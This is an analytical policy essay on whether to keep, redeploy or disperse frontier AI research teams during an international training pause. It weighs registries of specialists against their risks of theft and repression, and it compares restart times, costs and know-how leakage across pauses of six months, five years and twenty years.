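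A records check can't reveal what a person intends. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept his access to dangerous pathogens until late 2007, more than four years after the checks began, and died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone didn't establish where the anthrax came from. But if the FBI was right, the checks repeatedly cleared him after he had carried out the attacks.

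The programme has also had institutional failures. According to The Scientist, GAO found in 2017 that it "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight", partly because it lacked independence. In 2014 a government scientist had found decades-old vials of smallpox that were not on any inventory. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that the programme covers only certain agents and toxins, and that privately funded research generally falls outside other federal policy.

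The programme shows that a government can keep a current list of about 9,000 specialists, but the list exists to control access to pathogens. To leave the programme, a laboratory must prove that it has destroyed its pathogens or passed them to another registered laboratory, and its staff can then drop off the list. An AI registry couldn't use the same test to remove people, because researchers keep what they know when they leave the field.

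South Korea has planned something closer to a true registry, a government roster of engineers in 12 industries, including chips, batteries and robotics (KED Global, *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks*, 2022). Employers would register their key staff, including foreigners, and if a serious leak occurred, the ministry could look up when those people had left the country. Privacy law required each engineer's consent. Companies had asked for help against poaching but were reluctant to hand over the names, which they treat as trade secrets and sometimes hide even from their own departments. A year later, a former Samsung executive told The Korea Times (2023) that skilled workers were still much harder to track than products.

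China already has a list of key AI personnel. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, says that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies now need official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose people by how important they judge them to be to the country, not only by rank or employer. *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of later Bloomberg reporting, says that by September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, and that Beijing plans to lengthen the list. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on it.

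Arms control treaties mostly don't require countries to name people. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to declare plants and activities. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement to nuclear inspection agreements, requires them to declare where they do research on the nuclear fuel cycle, but not who does it. Declaring places works for weapons that need a large plant, because the plant doesn't move and has an owner, but a scattered frontier team has no plant to declare.

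### Who should be on it

A workable rule might be to register anyone who, in the two years before a pause, helped design or carry out a training run above the draft treaty's cap or had access to a frontier company's unpublished training methods. Employers could supply most of the names from their access records. Some people would be hard to classify under this rule.

A covert project would badly need an engineer who has kept thousands of chips working together through a long training run, but another engineer with the same job title may only have kept servers running for customers. A registry based on job titles would include both or neither, while records of who was on call during training runs would distinguish them. Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring chip companies would be cheaper than tracking the people who design and make chips, since a few rogue engineers would struggle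 to build a chip factory.

A doctoral student with one important idea may never have worked for a frontier company, so no employer would report him. Barnett found that many useful ideas need no more than eight H100s to develop. Officials can't list people for ideas they haven't heard about, and adding an unknown student to the registry would reveal to everyone who could read it that his idea was valuable. The draft treaty handles this case better because it focuses on the idea and calls for each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted research. A student who expected years of interviews after reporting his discovery might say nothing, so a government should probably keep him on the list for no more than a year or two.

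Retired team leaders are easy to miss because they have no employer. A retired leader may no longer write good code, but she knows which former colleagues to recruit, and they would answer her calls. She should stay on the registry until her knowledge is out of date, which could take many years if the pause also stops research.

Refusing to register is weak evidence that a specialist would break the pause, and a clever violator would register anyway. Suppose that five of 5,000 specialists would join a covert project and that four of those five refuse to register. If 2 per cent of the others also refuse, on grounds of privacy or principle, about 104 people will refuse, and only four of them will be dangerous. A fine and an interview would be a reasonable response to refusal, but prison would mostly punish people who had no intention of breaking the pause.

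The number of people on the list matters as much as the criteria for including them. The table assumes that inspectors interview each person twice a year, that each inspector conducts 200 interviews a year, and that 2 per cent of people lose touch each year for innocent reasons.

| People on the list | Inspectors needed | Innocent people to trace each year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
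| 70,000 | 700 | 1,400 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 20,000 |

A list of about 5,000 people looks manageable. A list of 150 would be easier to maintain, but it would leave out 97 per cent of the technical staff at top companies, and a covert project could recruit from the other 4,850 without triggering an alert. On a list of 70,000, a few real recruits would be hard to pick out among 1,400 people who had moved house and forgotten to report it. With the list of 5,000, a government could save more effort by regularly interviewing only the most experienced few hundred and asking the rest only to report a change of job.

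### A guide for recruiters and assassins

A list of a country's most valuable specialists would be worth stealing. In March 1945 a Polish laboratory technician found the pieces of the Osenberg List, a catalogue of scientists and engineers working for Nazi Germany, in a toilet that had not flushed properly. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *World War II*, an American officer, Major Robert Staver, used it to draw up his own list of people to interrogate, with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun at the top. The United States eventually recruited roughly 1,600 German scientists, according to Schumm's History.com article.

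The UN Security Council put the Iranian physicist Fereydoon Abbasi on a sanctions list in 2007, according to Physics World. He survived an assassination attempt in 2010, and Israel killed him in June 2025. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) reports a complaint by Iran's envoy that the International Atomic Energy Agency had made other Iranian scientists targets by naming them in a 2011 report. Neither episode proves that publishing a name led to an attack, since Israel had its own intelligence and Iran had a motive to blame the inspectors. But the Institute for Science and International Security argues that only a few people probably had full knowledge of Iran's weapons work, which would give an attacker a reason to kill them. A list of the equivalent people in AI would show an attacker whom to target.

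Governments can't promise to keep such a list safe. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken the security-clearance files of 21.5 million people. Iran's intelligence ministry claims to have obtained details of 189 Israeli nuclear experts, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files*.

Many of the names in an AI registry would already be public in the contributor lists of published models, and most researchers want their work to be known. Someone who stole the registry would gain mainly by learning where people live now and which of them matter most. The registry could leave out home addresses, family details and any ranking by importance. If a government interviewed some people more often than others, it could keep that schedule in a separate system.

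### Repression, unfairness and old data

China's travel list shows how a record of valuable people can become a means of controlling them and their families. Bloomberg warns that engineers with global ambitions may now leave earlier in their careers, before officials notice them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Western countries should keep their specialists through better funding and carefully designed research security rather than copy these controls.

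Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that an unrestricted race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They add that narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries would reduce the danger of abuse. The comparison with a race may justify a treaty, but it doesn't establish whether the treaty needs a registry or what the registry should be allowed to do. A law could at least let registered people travel without permission, exclude their relatives, and end registration with the pause unless the legislature renews it. The draft treaty already counts a government's restrictions on a whistleblower's movement as retaliation.

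Such limits would matter most where courts can enforce them. In a country that already controls its specialists' travel, a treaty registry might change little in practice but make the existing controls seem more legitimate.

Registering AI specialists also raises a fairness problem that the pathogen programme mostly avoids. Scientists in that programme apply for approval because they want access to something dangerous, whereas AI specialists would be registered for work that was legal when they did it. One engineer at a large South Korean company asked KED Global whether the planned roster amounted to treating engineers as potential criminals, and a lawyer warned that having to tell foreign recruits about it would put them off. Filling in two short forms a year is a small burden, but the stigma could be a larger one, and a future employer might decide that somebody with regular visits from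 inspectors was too much trouble. Paying people for their time and making it illegal to reject them for being registered would help a little.

Finally, the list would become outdated as people died, retired, changed their names or forgot what they knew, and newcomers might learn dangerous skills on approved projects. Entries could expire after three years, like the FBI's checks, unless officials gave a reason for renewing them. Automation is a harder problem, because even a perfect list of human experts would become less useful as AI systems took over the research. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, although the systems are easier to copy and hide.

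### Who keeps the list

Employers know best who did what, but they have no authority over people who have left, could go bankrupt during a pause, and might hide the staff they most wanted to keep. A state could use its tax records and legal powers to maintain a registry, but it is also the body most able to misuse one, and other governments would not trust its claim that the registry was complete.

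Under the draft treaty, an international body would not be a neutral holder of the registries. Article IX includes a commitment to protect personal information as far as possible, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it holds, including any registries, without filtering. Each government would therefore receive the names and workplaces of the other's best specialists, and neither is likely to agree to that.

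A split arrangement might be more acceptable, with each state keeping its own list and giving the international body only a count and a digital fingerprint, a short code that reveals no names but stops matching the list if anyone alters an entry. Inspectors would then pick entries at random and ask to meet those people, without seeing the other names. If a government had secretly moved 5 per cent of its listed specialists to a covert project, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them in 60 interviews. If it had moved 1 per cent, they would need about 300 interviews for the same chance.

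A government could still leave its most important people off the list from the start. Inspectors could catch some omissions by comparing the list with the credits on published models, but they would learn much less about companies that don't publish full credits, such as Anthropic and xAI.

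## How the length and aim of a pause change the choice

Some supporters of a training pause want a few months to fix a security problem or negotiate. Others want AI to advance slowly for about a decade, and others want nobody to build superintelligence for a generation. A team that could resume training within weeks is useful to the first group but alarming to the last. Disagreement about keeping teams together therefore comes partly from these different aims.

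### A short pause with a planned restart

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. The letter left the word vague, and IFP, an American think tank, proposed a definition. The government would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and talent into serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. IFP openly proposes this redeployment, but it is only an inference that the staff would also stay together.

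AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) starts with a blunter measure, a temporary pause during which companies would have to spend all their computing power running existing models for outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume, such as reserving 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. It points out that companies could use the pause to stockpile training data, and that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Both problems depend on the companies still having their staff, though the proposal is mainly about chips.

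A fast restart is useful here whether the pause goes to plan or fails. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A government that followed this advice would need its teams in case research had to resume, but keeping all of them ready would weaken the signal to China.

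Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If dispersing the teams added six months to restart time, it could use up half or all of that lead.

A six-month pause leaves little time to disperse a team. Someone who resigned in the first week and spent six months on garden leave would start the new job at about the time the old team resumed training. The danger in a short pause is that it may begin close to a dangerous capability, so an intact team could reach it within weeks of deciding to cheat. Locking up the chips and model weights would reduce that risk more than breaking up the staff would.

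### A slowdown of about a decade

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan begins with countries declaring their computing power and the whole world temporarily halting new training runs, followed by long negotiations. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train the new models in monitored data centres. The two governments would jointly raise a cap on capabilities,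 then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts while alignment work continued.

If existing companies do the training, many frontier teams would presumably keep their jobs and stay in practice. That would help them restart quickly when the opening halt ended. After that, the same people would know how to train a model above the ceiling, a risk that inspectors would have to manage for ten years.

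Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and the plan estimates that about 1.5 per cent of existing chips would escape the count. It also estimates that a covert project with those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Experienced recruits might shorten that time, so where specialists go matters to the schedule, even though most of the plan is about chips.

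### What leavers carry when methods are public

Plan A's openness weakens the usual argument against dispersal, because a researcher who leaves a company that has published its training methods has fewer secrets to take elsewhere. The AI Futures Project also expects publication to discourage companies from paying for new methods, since rivals could copy them. It wants most progress to come from adding chips, which are easier to monitor than ideas.

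But published methods don't include tacit knowledge, which Britain's bomb scientists found they lacked when they came home from Los Alamos. Plan A makes a related distinction between methods that spread easily, such as a new network design, and those that don't, such as a huge library of reinforcement learning tasks or software built around particular chips. A covert project could read about the first kind, but it would still benefit from people who had worked with the second.

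Researchers could also leave with unpublished ideas. In the discussion of the plan on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that being first with a new method would still be worth a lot. Another reported that one of the plan's authors had accepted on a podcast that regulation, not openness, must be the main way to slow new methods.

A treaty that banned publication, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, would keep every unpublished method valuable for longer. Breaking up teams would therefore be most useful during a long halt, but the people who left them would also pose the greatest risk.

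### A halt of decades

Scher and colleagues set no date for ending their halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists conditions they suggest for lifting it: a consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. In their draft, they foresee unemployed experts but don't tell employers to keep or dissolve teams. Plan A includes a similar option, called Plan S, which one LessWrong reader describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years.

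For most of such a halt, a team that can restart quickly is a danger. It is some insurance in case other countries cheat. The monitored project would eventually need experienced people, but it could train new ones.

In July 2026 a commenter on LessWrong argued for going much further than Plan A, which in the commenter's view left researchers too free to discover more efficient methods. The commenter wanted to "dissolve the labs" and make it illegal to found another, to fund AI research, or to train people for it, though existing models could stay in service. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered "That's reasonable" and said that the scenario included Plan S because it "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo may have been endorsing a milder version of the proposal, because the commenter admitted to editing the comment for half an hour after his reply appeared.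 An earlier reply in the same exchange had warned that restricting what researchers may tell each other would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

The commenter put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control at 98 per cent if the laboratories carried on much as before. Anyone who believes that has almost no reason to preserve the ability to restart. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects AI to cure diseases would give up a good deal to preserve it. The two could agree completely about how teams lose skill and still disagree about whether to keep a team together.

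Another commenter proposed that governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, and scatter the chip companies' teams "so institutional knowledge is lost". The commenter estimated that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. Chip-making know-how depends on a long chain of suppliers and equipment. A scattered frontier AI team would probably be much quicker to rebuild, because its code could survive intact and its former members would need only chips.

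The plan's side replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world full of monitored data centres, but might gain a decisive one if everybody else had dismantled theirs. The commenter answered that chips mostly break after about five years of use and that spies would probably find the project. Dispersing teams creates the same problem. If every lawful team has scattered, a covert team that has stayed in practice has no rivals, so the reward for cheating goes up.

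### Idle chips and idle teams

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A holds back software while letting computing power grow. Total computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, governments or companies could use all of it for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson calculates that one that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who cheated could also adopt all the published methods that regulators had banned.

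Plan A proposes putting each side's data centres where the other could destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. He is sympathetic to the plan overall but leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly.

An idle frontier team resembles this reserve in that only a rule stops it from doing forbidden work, but it is otherwise much less like tinder. Chips can pile up for a decade, while an idle team shrinks and gets out of practice. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that AI progress helps a laboratory attract and keep researchers, so a halt in progress should make them harder to keep. People can also refuse an order or report it to inspectors. But governments can lock up or destroy chips, whereas a team's knowledge goes wherever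 its members go.

The two reserves, an intact team and accumulated computing power, are most dangerous together. Suppose an intact team needs one month to restart and a scattered one needs seven. If reaching superintelligence then takes a year, the totals are 13 and 19 months, so dispersal lengthens the wait by less than half. With the computing power of 2033, reaching superintelligence after the restart would take only two weeks. The intact team would need about one and a half months in total and the scattered one about seven and a half, so dispersal would make the wait five times as long. Extra chips would not shorten the time it takes to reassemble a team. In the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a reader made the similar point that some steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips there are.

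This holds only as long as restarting requires people. By the mid-2030s in Plan A, millions of AI systems would be about as capable as the best human experts, and anyone breaking the pause could use them instead of people. Dispersal would therefore delay a restart the most in the early years, when chips were piling up but AI systems couldn't yet do the research alone.

### Ending the pause

A team's value as a reserve also depends on how the agreement ends. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none included conditions for ending the agreement entirely. They mostly specified how a dissatisfied country could leave.

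Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. That is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took, and Finke wants members to have time to stay ahead of a non-member that suddenly acquires enough chips.

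A country with an intact team could use the four-month notice period to prepare and begin training the day it ended, while a country that needed a year to reassemble its specialists would start eight months later. Diplomats negotiating the notice period are therefore also negotiating, perhaps without realising it, how ready each side's staff may be.

A known end date creates another problem. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand. Even a company that had let its team disperse might start rehiring in the fourth year, so inspectors would have to watch recruitment most closely near the end. Finke envisages raising the limit on training in steps. This would help because teams could grow with the limit, and companies would gain little from having a full team as soon as the pause ended.

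### Six months, five years and twenty years

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements. They assume a strict pause that also limits research, and 5,000 specialists, each paid $1 million a year while idle.

| Length and type of team | Restart time | Ease of watching | Spread of know-how | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, idle | Weeks | Easy | Very little | About $2.5 billion |
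| Six months, redeployed | Weeks | Fairly easy | Very little | Low, as the work pays for much of it |
| Six months, dispersed | Several months | Hard | Some, while secrets are fresh | Low at first, but rehiring is expensive |
| Five years, idle | Six months to a year | Easy | A slow leak as people leave | Up to $25 billion |
| Five years, redeployed | Three to nine months | Moderate | A slow leak | Low to moderate |
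| Five years, dispersed | One to three years | Hard | Most serious in the first two years | Tracking, and perhaps stipends for a few |
| Twenty years, idle | Years | Easy, but few original members are left | Small after the first decade | Up to $100 billion |
| Twenty years, redeployed | A year or more | Moderate | Small, unless the work trains newcomers | Low to moderate |
| Twenty years, dispersed | Years | Hard at first, less important later | Serious early, then small | Mostly in the first decade |

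The restart times depend mainly on how many people would still be there. If a tenth of an intact team leaves each year, 95 per cent remain after six months, 59 per cent after five years and 12 per cent after twenty. Working ties would disappear faster, with about 35 per cent of the original pairs of colleagues remaining after five years and between 1 and 2 per cent after twenty. A company could hire replacements, but an idle team would have little work to train them on.

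Redeployed teams restart a little faster than idle ones because they stay in practice, but their work is harder to tell apart from forbidden research. The figures for dispersed teams are the least certain because they depend on how many people would want to return and whether those people had moved abroad. AI systems that could take over the research would shorten every restart time in the table.

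For a six-month pause, keeping the team together is clearly better unless the government itself is likely to cheat. For a twenty-year pause, paying people to be idle is a waste of money, because governments could spend $100 billion and end up with about 600 of the original 5,000 specialists, many of them near retirement. A five-year pause is the hard case because dispersal might add a year or two to restart time, a large gain for anyone worried about a breakout, but it would also release know-how while it was still useful.

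### A small core and staged release

A government could keep part of a team together and let the rest disperse. Suppose a company has a frontier team of 1,000. It could keep a core of 150 on permitted work and release the other 850 at 50 a month. The last of them would leave after 17 months and finish a year's garden leave after 29. Paying each member of the core $1 million a year would cost the government $150 million a year, compared with $1 billion for the whole team.

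If David Luan is right, 150 people might be enough to build a frontier model. Keeping only a core team chosen for talent would therefore save 85 per cent of the money but leave most of the danger.

A core team would be safer if it lacked a skill essential to training frontier models. It could include people who understand the old code and can teach, while the engineers who run the largest clusters worked elsewhere, serving existing models. Neither group could easily train a frontier model alone, and inspectors could watch for attempts to bring them together. However, a lawful restart would take longer. If the core could only double each year, it would take almost three years to get back to 1,000 people, though returning colleagues could make that much quicker.

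The order of release matters too. People who evaluate finished models or support customers could leave first, and senior pre-training researchers could leave last, once the government has found them jobs in places that inspectors can visit.

Governments may not know at the start how long the pause will last. Plan A opens with a temporary halt, Lifland's proposal could lead to a long agreement or a reluctant restart, and a five-year treaty might be extended. Davidson argues that this kind of uncertainty is a reason to limit chips first, because a government can add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy them. The same reasoning favours keeping teams together for the first few months, since a government can release staff later but can't easily bring them back.

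But delaying dispersal gives a company more reason to oppose the pause, because a company that still has its whole team has more to gain from ending it. The company also has more people to lobby for that. A government that plans to release staff eventually should set the dates in advance, so that the releases go ahead unless it decides to stop them.

### When one side keeps its teams

Plans for a coordinated pause usually require everyone to stop together. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic's version would need participation from the leading laboratories and a credible way for them to show that they had slowed. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposal for frontier laboratories in several countries to suspend work simultaneously. But two countries that stop training on the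 same day can still differ greatly in how ready they are to restart.

Suppose one country keeps its teams and can restart in two months, while its rival disperses them and needs twelve. If the agreement collapses, the first country gains ten months on its rival. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so China could move ahead if it kept its teams and the United States did not. Each government would foresee this and keep its teams in case the other did. Both could end up with intact teams even if both would have preferred that neither had them.

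A rule that let each side keep 150 specialists would be easy to get round, because one team of 150 could restart training much faster than ten separate groups of 15. A treaty would therefore have to limit the size of groups as well as the total. The two sides might also want different limits, because a ready team is more useful to a country with more chips for it to use.

Another possibility is to put the American and Chinese cores in one monitored project, like the one Scher and colleagues envisage. If either government withdrew its people, the other would notice at once, and the half that left would lose many of its working ties. The drawback is that if the researchers found a dangerously efficient method, both governments would learn it, and each could use it in secret. A participant in the LessWrong exchange raised this objection when the first commenter suggested posting Chinese researchers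 in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

If the two governments preferred to let their teams scatter, they could do it in matched steps. Each might release 50 named specialists a month and continue only after its inspectors had interviewed the other side's 50 in their new jobs. If each side started with 1,000 specialists, a government that stopped releasing them would have only about 50 more than the other before the other noticed. Both would be tempted to release the least important people first. They could prevent that by letting each side choose some of the people the other releases, but only if they were willing to show each other lists of their specialists.
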